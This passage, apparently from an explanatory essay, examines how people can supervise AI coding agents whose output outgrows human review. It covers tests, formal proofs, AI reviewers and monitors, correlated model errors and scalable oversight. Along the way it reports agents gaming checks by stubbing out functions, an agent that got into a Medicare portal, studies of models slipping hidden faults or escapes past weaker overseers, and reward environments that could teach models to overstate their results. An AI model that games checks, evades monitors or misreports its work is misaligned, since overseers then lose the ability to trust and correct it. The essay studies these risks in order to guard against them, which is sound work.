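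A team at OpenAI relied heavily on such rules. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product that the team began in late August 2025 with an empty code base. Five months later it had about a million lines of code, none of which a person had typed, and hundreds of people inside the company had used it. Three engineers, later seven, had directed agents through about 1,500 pull requests. To read all the code, the original three would each have had to read about 3,000 lines per working day. The team allows human review but doesn't require it.

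Linters at OpenAI limit the size of files and allow parts of the program to depend on each other only in a fixed order. When an agent breaks a rule, the error message includes instructions for fixing it. The team used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor code by hand. It then wrote its preferences as rules and had agents check for violations regularly. Most of the resulting corrections take a person less than a minute to review.

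These rules don't establish whether the product works. People had to check that, and their limited capacity to do so became the team's bottleneck, so the engineers let agents start the application, click through it and read its logs. An agent could then check whether the application started within 800 milliseconds, or record a video of a fault before and after the repair. People still turned users' feedback into acceptance criteria.

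In *Harness Engineering*, Böckeler (2026) objects that the measures OpenAI describes concern the internal quality of the code, and that checks on what the product does are missing. This is slightly harsh, because the agents do operate the application, but Lopopolo doesn't report how many faults reached users. Böckeler also points out that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. The OpenAI team merges changes with few mandatory checks because it finds mistakes easy to correct and waiting wasteful. That may suit an internal product whose users can report a fault to a colleague, but much less the shop's payment code. Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know whether the structure will hold up over years.

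### Checking against something that already works

Agents can do more without supervision when they have a working program to compare their results with. In early 2026 the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had sixteen agents write a compiler for the programming language C. He reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that they produced 100,000 lines in two weeks for just under $20,000. He put most of his effort into the tests, because agents will solve the wrong problem unless the tests are "nearly perfect".

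Carlini could use existing test suites for C compilers, and there were plenty of existing programs to compile. When the agents moved on to the core of the Linux operating system, they all got stuck on the same fault. Carlini then used GCC, an established compiler, for most of the files, chosen at random, and the new compiler for the rest. If Linux ran, the new compiler had handled its share correctly. If not, he could give more of the files back to GCC until he found the faulty ones. Each agent could then work on different faults in different files.

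The finished compiler passes 99% of most test suites and can build Linux, but it relies on GCC for an early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. The programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisations switched off. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones. The compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026). Carlini was uneasy because people can easily see tests pass and assume the job is done, which he says is rarely the case.

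A larger project had an even better reference. Bun, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, gets more than 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using agents to translate its 535,496 lines from the language Zig into Rust in 11 days, with about 64 agents working at once at the peak. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. He created Bun and works for Anthropic, which makes the model he used, so he isn't a neutral judge.

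The old version of Bun showed what the new one should do. Bun's tests were written in a third language, so the same tests could run on both versions, and on Linux they made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the translation only after every test had passed on every platform. He confirmed that the tests were running, and reports that nobody had skipped or deleted any. These precautions mattered because agents had earlier responded to an instruction to make the code compile by replacing troublesome functions with empty ones.

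Even so, 19 known faults got through. In one, an agent left in a provisional number that cut how many file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. The tests passed, but real projects ran into the limit. Sumner also went through the translation guide, checked what the AI reviewers were catching and compared much of the new code with the old side by side.

Later evidence is favourable so far. Anthropic has shipped the Rust version inside Claude Code since June 2026, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed a difference except that it starts faster. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that the Rust version is widely used. The Rust version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one.

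| Project | What the agents' work had to match | Did that exist beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's product | Tests, structural rules and criteria drawn from users' feedback | No |
| StrongDM's software | Hidden scenarios and imitations of outside services | The services and their client libraries did, but the scenarios didn't |
| C compiler | Test suites, existing programs and GCC | Yes |
| Bun | Its own tests and the old version | Yes |

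Carlini's and Sumner's agents worked on tasks where other people had already spent years working out and recording the right behaviour. Agents may not do as well on a new product, where somebody still has to decide what the right behaviour is.

### Formal specifications

Sumner chose Rust because its compiler enforces rules that no set of test cases could. Many of Bun's crashes came from code that used memory after releasing it, or released it twice. Rust's compiler rules out both errors in every possible run of the program, except in passages that programmers mark "unsafe" to do things the compiler can't verify. About 27,000 of the new version's 780,000 lines are in such passages, so a person looking for these memory errors can start with less than 4% of the code.

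A formal specification extends this idea to what a program is for. It states a requirement in mathematics or code, so exactly that nobody can dispute whether a given result meets it. Suppose the engineer asks for a program that sorts a list of prices, and specifies only that the output is in order:

for any two neighbouring items in the output, first item ≤ second item

A program that returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no neighbours in the wrong order. So she adds that the output must contain the same items. If she means only that every price in one list must appear somewhere in the other, a program can turn 5, 3, 3 into 3, 5 and lose a price. She has to count:

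for every price p, number of times p occurs in the output = number of times p occurs in the input

Every list of prices now has exactly one correct output. If she knows that the program always meets both requirements, she can trust its answers without reading it, however long it is. But she still has to judge the requirements themselves, and the version that lets the program lose a price looks reasonable at first. She also has to notice what they leave out, such as a limit on how long the program may take or a ban on sending the prices to anyone else.

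Even sorting leaves decisions to her when the items aren't plain numbers. If the program sorts orders by date, either of two orders from the same day can come first. This is harmless in a report, but it matters if the shop has one kettle left and sends it to whoever is first on the list.

A computer can use the specification as a test by generating a million random lists, running the program on each and checking both requirements, so nobody has to write down a million right answers. Farrag describes a system that turns descriptions of behaviour into tests, and reports mutation scores of 86% to 100% for it. A mutation score is the share of deliberately broken programs that the tests catch. A high score means that the tests are sensitive to changes in the program, but not that they check for what people want. If the specification omitted the requirement that no prices be lost, the tests could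 catch every program that puts prices in the wrong order and still pass one that always returns an empty list.

Farrag argues that the discipline of writing specifications, not the capability of models, limits how dependable AI-written software can be. That seems too strong, because better models can make up for some gaps in a specification. A capable model asked in plain English to sort a list can work out that the person wants all the items back, so it won't return an empty list. Better models help least with facts they have no way of knowing, such as a sales team's wish to show sold-out items.

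### Proofs

Testing the sorting program on a million random lists leaves infinitely many untried, whereas a proof covers them all. Lean is a language in which people and AI models can write programs, statements about them and proofs of those statements. An agent could write the program in Lean and prove that it meets both requirements for every list. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, then checks each step of the proof against a fixed set of logical rules.

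Finding a proof can take great ingenuity, but checking one is mechanical because each step either follows the rules or doesn't. The kernel, the program that does the checking, rejects any proof with an invalid step, whether the agent that wrote it was careless or deceitful. It is small enough for experts to study closely, and people have written separate checkers for the same proofs. Supervisors can therefore trust one piece of code that rarely changes instead of judging the agents' new work every morning.

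A person must still read the statement that the agent proved and every definition it depends on. If an agent defines "in order" so that every list qualifies, the kernel will accept the proof, because it is valid under that definition. The person also needs to know the proof's assumptions. Lean can list them, including any gap that the agent filled with a placeholder.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. With a Lean proof, a mathematician can check a result by confirming that the formal statement matches the theorem in the manuscript, instead of following the whole argument. If following the argument took an expert two days per manuscript, reading all 722 would take about six working years. Even with a Lean proof, the mathematician has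 to decide whether the theorem is interesting, and may want to read the proof for its ideas.

Software has been harder to verify. In 2009 the team that built seL4, the core of an operating system, reported a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C met their specification. The proof took about 20 person-years and was some 200,000 lines long. At that rate, verifying a million lines of C would take about 2,300 person-years. The team also had to assume that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly.

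Proof can make software more reliable where it is feasible. The developers of CompCert, a C compiler, proved that its central stages preserve the meaning of a program. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah reported testing several compilers with randomly generated programs. After about six years of computing time, they had found cases where the other compilers produced wrong code, but none where the proved part of CompCert did. The faults they did find in CompCert came from parts that the proof didn't cover. Carlini's compiler has passed a great many tests, but nobody has proved anything comparable about it.

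Models that can write Lean proofs of new mathematics could probably do much of the work of proving software correct, and a proof might then take computing time instead of decades of expert labour. They would help less with the specification, which a person has to understand in order to rely on the proof. The specification for the seL4 kernel had nearly 5,000 lines, more than half as many as the program.

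### Work without a full specification

Most of what people ask agents to do has no full specification. Nobody can define a good checkout page as exactly as a sorted list, and for many jobs a complete definition would take longer to write than the work would take to do. The benchmark audits found that experts often fail to specify even a small repair properly. The most damaging omissions are also likely to be requirements that nobody thought of.

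A partial specification can still reduce her reading. Her twenty agents leave ten hours of reading each night, and if automatic checks let her skip a fifth of it, the rest would fit into her working day. For the payment code, she could require that the shop never charges an order twice and never refunds more than the customer paid. Each rule takes one sentence to state and applies every night from then on. If a rule takes her half an hour to set up and saves five minutes of reading a night, she recovers the setup time in six nights.

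Partial checks can sometimes catch what she didn't foresee. Before the agent speeds up the search, she could save the results of last month's thousand most common searches and have a program list every product that disappears from them afterwards. Any missing sold-out items would be in the list even if she hadn't thought of them in advance, and she would only have to decide whether she minded. This is Sumner's method on a small scale, with the shop's old behaviour as the reference. It works for changes to something that already exists, which make up a good part of her agents' work.

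Automated checking helps less with the eleven-page report on why refunds rose in the spring. A program can check that the report's figures agree with the accounts and that the refunds for each product add up to the total. If the report attributes the rise to a faulty batch of kettles, the program can confirm that customers returned many kettles in April. It can't determine whether the batch was faulty or the product page listed the wrong size, so the engineer still has to read the argument.

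## AI reviewers and monitors between the agents and the supervisor

No fixed rule can decide whether the refund report's argument holds up, but another language model can read it and flag that customers started returning kettles before the faulty batch arrived. A company can use AI reviewers like this to check finished work, and AI monitors to watch agents as they act and alert a person.

In the online shop, an agent might finish the new search at 23:00 and open a pull request. An AI reviewer receives the engineer's job description, the changed code and a runnable copy of the program. It reads the change, perhaps writes some tests, and returns a verdict with reasons. If it rejects the change, the agent tries again. Meanwhile, a monitor scores each agent's commands for how suspicious they look. When a score passes a set level, the system blocks the command, has another model look more closely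 or wakes somebody. At 09:00 the engineer sees the changes the reviewer accepted, the disputes the models couldn't settle and the alarms that are still open. She will probably never look at the rest, which stays in the logs.

### Checking that grows with the work

The main argument for using AI reviewers and monitors is that no other kind of checking can grow with the work and still use something like judgement. A company that doubles its agents can double its AI reviewers on the same day. Tests and proofs also run without people, but somebody has to specify what they check.

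AI review is also cheap. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 review repairs to a public web framework. At the default setting, a review cost about 9 cents and typically took 39 seconds. At that rate, reviewing the engineer's seventeen pull requests would cost about $1.60 and take 11 minutes, compared with nearly seven hours of her time. Reviewing larger changes would cost more, but probably still far less than her time.

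An AI reviewer can also check work at 02:00, before a fault has had much time to spread, and there is no obvious reason for its hundredth review to be worse than its first. Shen and colleagues repeated twenty of the reviews and none of the verdicts changed, though with so few repeats the true rate of changed verdicts could be as high as 16%. These advantages help explain why AI review spread to 84% of pull requests at the company He and colleagues studied, where bots wrote about half of all review comments.

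### What AI reviewers catch

Anthropic tested its AI reviewer on past changes to its own code and found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site, before they reached users. Anthropic's engineers and other checks had already missed those bugs, so the figure measures what the reviewer would have added to the existing review, not the share of all bugs it catches. The figure excludes false alarms and bugs that never caused an incident, and it assumes that somebody would have acted on every warning. People wrote the code in the test, so the result may not hold for code that Claude wrote.

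Independent tests from 2026 vary widely. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) gave review agents 584 pull requests that each contained a known defect. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) used 1,800 review tasks and separated bugs that people had found before merging from those they found only afterwards. Shen and colleagues focused on changes that pass the ordinary tests but fail stricter ones, which are particularly worrying for a supervisor.

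| Test | What the reviewer had to catch | Share the best reviewer caught |
|---|---|---|
| Pereira and colleagues | Known defects | About 33% |
| *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* | Bugs people found before merging | 79.6% |
| *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* | Bugs people found only after merging | 64.2% |
| Shen and colleagues | Wrong changes that passed the ordinary tests | 55% |

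The tests used different models, bugs and rules for what counts as a catch, so differences between their results don't mean much. The 64.2% result is encouraging because people had missed all of those bugs before merging. But the same reviewers did up to 25.5% worse on companies' private code, and also did worse on large pull requests that mixed several kinds of change, which an agent may well produce in a night. The reviewers mostly read and searched the code without running it, and the best model ran code in only 9.7% of its turns.

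Commercial products can also do much worse than the best research systems. Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1% of the defects in the test by Pereira and colleagues.

#### Accepting what looks right

Shen and colleagues had three Claude models of different sizes review the same 90 agent-written changes, of which 55 were wrong and 35 correct. Each model reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. Opus, the strongest, accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort. Haiku, the weakest, accepted 78% at low effort and 51% at high effort. Opus rejected 6% of the correct changes at every setting, while Haiku rejected up to 20%.

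Some of Opus's low-effort reviews resembled silent approvals by people. In 18 of the 90, it produced no reasoning before its verdict, and it accepted the change every time. Six of those 18 changes were wrong.

These results may understate how well the reviewers did. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the failing test checked, so accepting some of them may have been reasonable. The results may also overstate the reviewers' ability, because Opus seems to have memorized many of the official repairs in training. Given only the problem descriptions, it reproduced 67% of the lines in those repairs that the descriptions didn't already contain. It can't have memorized a company's private code in this way. But the memorization may not have helped, since reviews that drew on it accepted wrong changes more often than other reviews did.

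METR's study of passing changes suggests that roughly half of the changes that reach the reviewer are wrong. If so, at the rates for Opus at medium effort, about nine in ten of its rejections would be right, but a third of the changes it accepted would be wrong. The engineer could send rejected changes straight back to the agents, but would need to check the accepted ones further before merging them.

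#### Missing knowledge

The bugs a reviewer catches also depend on the information it has about the business. In small experiments described in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI reviewers caught some bugs in every run and others in none, depending on how much unstated knowledge was needed to spot them. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between known values. In all five runs, the reviewer commented on whether the values were in order and declared the function correct. The missing sold-out items are a similar fault.

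*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) finds that AI reviews often focus on different aspects of the code than human reviews do, so the two can complement each other. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 3,109 pull requests and found that projects merged 68% of those reviewed only by people and 45% of those reviewed only by AI. This doesn't establish that AI review is worse, because people may leave the changes they don't care about to the AI.

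### Shared blind spots

If one AI reviewer misses too much, a company can add another. Suppose that each misses 20% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they miss exactly the same faults, the pair still misses 20% and the second reviewer adds nothing. In general, if each misses a share p of the faults and their misses have a correlation of φ, which is 0 for unrelated mistakes and 1 for identical ones:

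share that both miss = p² + φ × p × (1 − p)

If p is 20% and φ is 0.4, the two reviewers together miss about 10%, compared with 20% for one reviewer and 4% for two independent reviewers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, each question had three wrong answers, so two models that both erred would choose the same one a third of the time by chance. They did so 60% of the time. In another set, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but accurate models tended to share mistakes even across companies.

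Kim and colleagues found that a model judging other models' answers gave too much credit to those less accurate than itself, because it accepted any wrong answer it would have given too. An AI reviewer can miss an agent's mistake for the same reason.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on at least 81% of questions even if they have nothing in common. The researchers therefore removed the agreement that chance would produce:

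similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

One study of nine judge models controlled for the accuracy of the models being judged and still found that each judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. One judge marked a smaller model from its own family 71% correct and a more accurate model from another company 67%. The study also found that, across 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

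If this trend continues, AI reviewers will become better but less independent. Together, they could still miss fewer faults. Two reviewers that each miss 5% of faults, with a correlation of 0.8 between their misses, would both miss about 4%, far less than the 10% in the earlier example. But a supervisor who sees two models agree may take their agreement as stronger evidence than it is, particularly about the faults that remain.

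#### Larger panels

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. If the models' mistakes had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one of the 1,000 items, but they were all wrong on 51. When they agreed unanimously, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli calculates how many independent votes a panel of k judges is worth:

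independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

The average correlation between the nine judges was 0.39, so together they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the number above 2.6. The panel did no better than its best member.

People often disagree about such sentences too, so some of the models' "mistakes" were only minority opinions. The questions are also very different from code review. But the problem doesn't seem limited to this test. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth only about 3.5 independent votes. Two versions of a model that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Mixing models helps somewhat but doesn't remove the shared mistakes.

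#### Models that review their own code

An agent and its reviewer often run on the same model, but the reviewer can still catch many of the agent's mistakes. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports an experiment in which models were asked to review the security of 89 pieces of their own code, each with a mathematically proven flaw. They identified 70 as vulnerable and missed 19. Because every piece contained a flaw, the experiment could not measure how often the models wrongly flag secure code.

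*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex review their own and each other's code drafts. Self-review had opposite effects on the two models. According to the paper, this may be because Claude had already caught most of what a second reading could find, whereas Codex had left more to correct. Reviewers sometimes replaced correct code with code that failed, which is a good reason to let them comment but not edit.

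Outsiders can rarely tell how independent a review was. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that public records usually list the review product but not the model behind it. The paper proposes planting faults in realistic pull requests and comparing reviewers that use the same model as the code's author, a related model and an unrelated one.

Until somebody runs such tests, giving a reviewer different information looks at least as promising as building it on a different brand of model. A reviewer that also receives the comparison of last month's searches can detect that products have disappeared, even if it makes all the same assumptions as the agent that wrote the code.

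### False alarms

A monitor faces a harder problem than a reviewer, because harmful actions are much rarer than faulty code. The company with 100 agents has 45,000 consequential actions to check each night. At one harmful action in 10,000, an average of 4.5 are harmful. Suppose that the monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones:

real alarms = 4.5 × 0.9 ≈ 4
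false alarms = 44,995.5 × 0.01 ≈ 450

There are about 454 alarms overnight, of which four are real. At five minutes each, checking them all would take one person about 38 hours. If every alarm went to the person on call, they would be paged every two minutes until morning. After a few nights, they would expect every alarm to be false, because 99% of them are.

A monitor that caught all the harmful actions would add only half an alarm to the 454, so catching more of them barely changes the workload. What matters is how often the monitor objects to a harmless action:

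| False alarms among harmless actions | Alarms a night | Share that are real | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 454 | 1% | 38 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49 | 8% | 4 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 47% | 43 minutes |

For the checking to fit into one hour a day, the monitor would have to catch 90% of harmful actions while raising false alarms on no more than about one in 5,700 harmless ones. A company can reduce false alarms by raising the score that triggers an alarm, but then the monitor will miss more harmful actions. *CR-Bench* (2026) describes the same trade-off in code review, where agents either miss serious defects or produce so many unhelpful comments that developers stop wanting to use them. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 89% of developers who had seen AI comments on pull requests checked whether the comments were valid, and 56% had dismissed or flagged unhelpful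 ones.

Blocking suspicious actions automatically saves the supervisor time but delays the agents. At 30 actions an hour and a 1% false-alarm rate, the monitor would wrongly stop each agent about once every three hours and 20 minutes. If a stopped agent had to wait for a person, only about one in ninety would still be working in the morning.

#### A second monitor for the alarms

A company can have another model examine the alarms before a person sees them. If this model dismisses 95% of the false alarms and passes on 95% of the real ones, about 26 alarms reach a person, who can check them in a little over two hours. The two stages together would still catch 86% of the harmful actions. Anthropic's internal system similarly narrows roughly 100,000 flagged transcripts a week to about 50 for people to review.

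The calculation assumes that the second model judges independently of the first. If the two share blind spots, a harmless command that triggers an alarm from one will probably trigger an alarm from the other, and far more than 26 alarms will get through. The dismissed alarms also need attention. If Anthropic's further review wrongly dismissed one transcript in a thousand, about 100 that deserved a person's attention would be missed each week, twice as many as people see.

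A monitor may do better if it can also read the reasoning an agent writes while deciding what to do. A command that deletes a folder looks the same whether the agent is tidying up or hiding a mistake, and the reasoning may show which. This evidence may be getting weaker. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its newest model's written reasoning is harder to monitor.

### Judging a stronger system

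Supervisors will also want to check work that is beyond their own abilities, or beyond those of any model they fully trust, a problem researchers call scalable oversight. In an early experiment reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people answered difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable model. They did substantially better than the model alone, and also better than they had without it.

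#### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge, which can be a person or another model. Suppose one model claims that the new payment code never charges a customer twice, and the other has to find a case where it does. The second model suggests that a customer might press "pay" again while the first payment is still going through. The first model points to the line that should prevent this, and they argue about whether it runs in time, so the engineer judging the debate has to assess that one line rather than all two thousand lines of the code.

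Debate works if lying is harder than exposing a lie. Each debater has a reason to look for the weakest point in the other's case, so the judge doesn't have to find it. But a debater may build a long argument in which every step looks plausible, and even an honest opponent may be unable to find the faulty step. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites mathematical work on when debate stays reliable despite such obfuscated arguments. The two debaters might also cooperate to deceive the judge, perhaps especially if they run on the same model.

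Besides debate, *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists proposals for self-critique, in which a model looks for faults in its own answer, and recursive reward modelling, in which models trained on human judgements help people judge stronger ones.

#### Chains of overseers

Another idea is to climb in small steps. A trusted model checks one that is slightly stronger. If that model passes, it checks the next, and so on. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well this would work, using games between a "Guard" that tries to keep control and a "Houdini" that tries to get past it. They gave each model Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, and calculated the Guard's chance of winning as:

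chance = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

If the Houdini's rating in a game is 400 points higher, the Guard wins about one game in eleven. The researchers also used a separate rating of each model's general ability and fitted lines relating it to the ratings in each game. Every link in a chain has to hold, so the chances multiply, and four links that each hold 80% of the time all hold only 41% of the time. Adding links makes each step smaller and safer but adds places to fail, and the best number of links depends on the game.

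The researchers chose the best number of links for each game and estimated the chance that the whole chain would hold when the final model was 400 points stronger in general ability than the first Guard:

| Game | What the stronger model tries to do | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hide its role from the other players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Persuade a judge of the wrong answer | 51.7% |
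| Backdoor Code | Get a hidden fault past a code reviewer | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

The debate result is less reassuring than it looks, because a judge would be right half the time by tossing a coin. All four chances fall further as the gap grows.

These numbers depend on the strong assumptions that the fitted lines continue without levelling off and that success at one link doesn't affect the next. The researchers measured general ability with ratings from a public site where people vote for the better of two answers. They also prompted the models to play a villain. In the code game, even the strongest Houdinis got past the weakest Guards only about half the time, so the 10% comes from extending the fitted lines, not from games played at that gap. Engels and colleagues present their work as a first step towards calculating such risks, and it is best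 to read the percentages that way.

The games also assume that the stronger model is trying to win. Most of the engineer's problems come from agents that misunderstand or overstate, and a weaker reviewer can catch many of these errors because nobody designed them to escape it. Deliberate deception is probably much harder to catch. Shen and colleagues cite a study in which an AI judge averaged only 55.4% accuracy when assessing security patches built to deceive it.

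### Who checks the checkers

A company could add a model to check the reviewers and another to check that one, but eventually a person has to decide that the checking is good enough. As with the agents' own reports, she can base part of that decision on facts that an ordinary program can confirm, such as whether the reviewer opened every changed file and ran the tests.

The engineer can also measure how much the reviewer misses by planting faults. This works much better with an AI reviewer than with a person, who would need weeks to review enough of them. At Opus's price, 500 reviews cost about $47. If the reviewer catches 250 of 500 planted faults, its true catch rate for faults of that kind is between about 46% and 54%. She can repeat the test whenever the model changes.

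Good reviewers could then turn much of the remaining work into questions small enough for a person to handle. For example, the engineer can read "Should sold-out products still appear in the search results?" in a few seconds and answer it better than any of the models. If each of her twenty jobs produced three such questions and she spent two minutes on each question, she would finish in two hours.

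But a question reaches her only if a model detects that there is a choice to make. The reviewers that missed the wrong way of estimating a rate would never have sent her a question about it. She therefore also needs to read work that the reviewers didn't select for her. Reading five randomly chosen accepted changes a day, at 24 minutes each, takes another two hours. After twenty working days she has read 100. If all of them are sound, and she would have recognised a fault, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the accepted changes are bad. That may be good enough for product pages, though not for the payment code.

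## Could unreviewed work lead to catastrophe?

A fault in the shop's payment code could overcharge thousands of customers, but the shop could refund them. Some researchers and AI executives fear a much larger loss, in which companies hand so much work to agents that dangerous faults build up until nobody can put them right. By catastrophe they mean damage on the scale of a national disaster or worse, up to people permanently losing control of AI systems. The argument has five premises:

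1. Agents' work grows faster than people's capacity to review it.
2. The work that nobody reviews will include some with serious consequences.
3. The substitutes for human review, such as tests and AI reviewers, miss some serious faults.
4. Competition keeps organisations from slowing down to the speed of review.
5. Undiscovered faults can accumulate until people can't reverse them.

Even if all five are true, they show only that a catastrophe could happen this way, not how likely it is.

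### Agents that do AI research

The argument is strongest for research on AI itself, because that work produces another model. If an agent at an AI company makes a mistake, the next model may learn it and then help to build the model after that, whereas a mistake by one of the shop's agents results in a bad web page.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on an expert workshop, describes an employee of a leading AI company who had used AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments. Each environment is a practice task with automatic scoring, and training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. A person who spent 24 minutes reading each environment would need ten working weeks to read a thousand. If thirty of them gave full marks to any report that claimed success, whether or not the work had succeeded, a model trained on them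 could learn to overstate its results. That model might then write the next thousand environments.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems. In its full form, a model develops its successor without human involvement. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sees a more than 60% chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

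*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast in the form of a story, illustrates the argument but isn't evidence for it. Researchers at a fictional company go to bed each night and wake to another week's progress, most of it made by AI. They work longer hours and take shifts around the clock to keep up. To follow everything, they would have to review in one working day what used to take five to produce. The story has two endings, one in which the company races on and humanity loses control, and another in which the company slows down and keeps control.

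#### Anthropic's index

Anthropic has an index of how much of its own AI research Claude does. According to Mint, the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, and Anthropic says that Claude "leads" the work. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

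Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to do the rating. No outsider has published a check of the ratings. The index also measures how much direction people give, not how much of the result they examine. A team that reads everything Claude produces at AL4 would get the same rating as one that reads only a summary. So the 26% is a sign of growing delegation, but it isn't the share of work that goes unreviewed.

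#### What the 97% experiment showed

In Anthropic's April 2026 experiment on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, agents closed 97% of a performance gap, calculated as:

share closed = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the weak supervisor scored 60% on its own and the strong model scored 80% after learning from correct answers, the agents' 97% of that gap would mean a score of 79.4%. The two human researchers' 23% would mean a score of 64.6%.

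But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A supervisor who saw only the score would have overestimated the method.

Anthropic has also tested whether its models can choose a good next step in research. It asked models what they would have done at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

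### Three possible futures

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, describe three ways this could develop.

In one scenario, progress stalls. Models may never learn the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, or the industry may run short of chips or electricity. Even then, the spread of today's models through the economy would change a great deal, but governments and companies would have the most time to adapt. Favaro and Clark think this scenario is unlikely, because nothing they can measure has slowed yet.

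In another scenario, AI does most of the research while people choose its direction and judge its results. A company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or more. Favaro and Clark believe AI companies are probably heading toward this scenario, and human review is already a bottleneck. With a hundred times as many results and the same number of reviewers, each reviewer would have a hundredth of the time for each result.

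In the last, models design their successors, and computing power determines the pace of progress. People would mostly oversee and verify the work of an expanding laboratory run by AI. Models might work out how to make AI do what people want, or be wise enough to stop if they couldn't. But today's rare cases of misbehaviour could become more frequent and harder to understand with each generation, until people lost control. Favaro and Clark add that people may be unable to build tools to tell which of these is happening.

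This account of the risks comes from employees of a company that profits when people believe its models are powerful, but the account also gives governments a reason to restrict that company.

### Work grows faster than review

This premise has the most direct evidence of the five. At the company He et al. studied, pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

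*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight the work needs and the oversight it gets. The paper points out that automation could also narrow this gap. Agents that write code leave researchers more time to check it. Agents also produce detailed logs, and a company can monitor them constantly, which people wouldn't accept for themselves. Better agents may make fewer errors and so need less oversight.

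But researchers may spend the time they save on making models more capable, which creates more work to oversee, and a company may decide it needs fewer researchers. How companies divide their resources gives some idea of what happens to the saved time. Mint reports that in one week of July 2026, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. For research driven by AI, the share was about 12%. These figures don't show whether this was enough, or how many hours people spent checking.

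The premise that supervisors will fall behind is convincing when it comes to reading the agents' work. Whether oversight as a whole falls behind depends on how well other checks can replace reading.

### Some of the unread work will matter

A company can sort the agents' work by risk, have people read the dangerous part and let the rest through. Several researchers recommend this, and the engineer does it when she reads every payment change and only samples the others.

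Sorting helps a great deal, but it makes mistakes. Suppose a company's agents produce 10,000 changes a week, and 200 of them could do serious harm if they were wrong. If the sorting flags 95% of those for review, ten a week still go unread, or about 520 a year. Most of those changes will be correct, so the company may go a long time without learning that its sorting misses any.

Supervisors also can't easily tell in advance which work will matter. The agent that got into the Medicare portal was researching medical spending, a job few people would have marked as dangerous. In AI research, a small program that removes poor text from training data may look routine, but it affects everything the next model learns.

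Limiting what agents can do works better than only sorting their jobs for review. An agent that can't reach the training data can't damage it, even if someone classified its job carelessly. But AI companies can limit access only partly, because they use agents to work on training. Unless a company gives up much of the benefit of using agents, some consequential work will almost certainly go unread.

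### The substitutes miss serious faults

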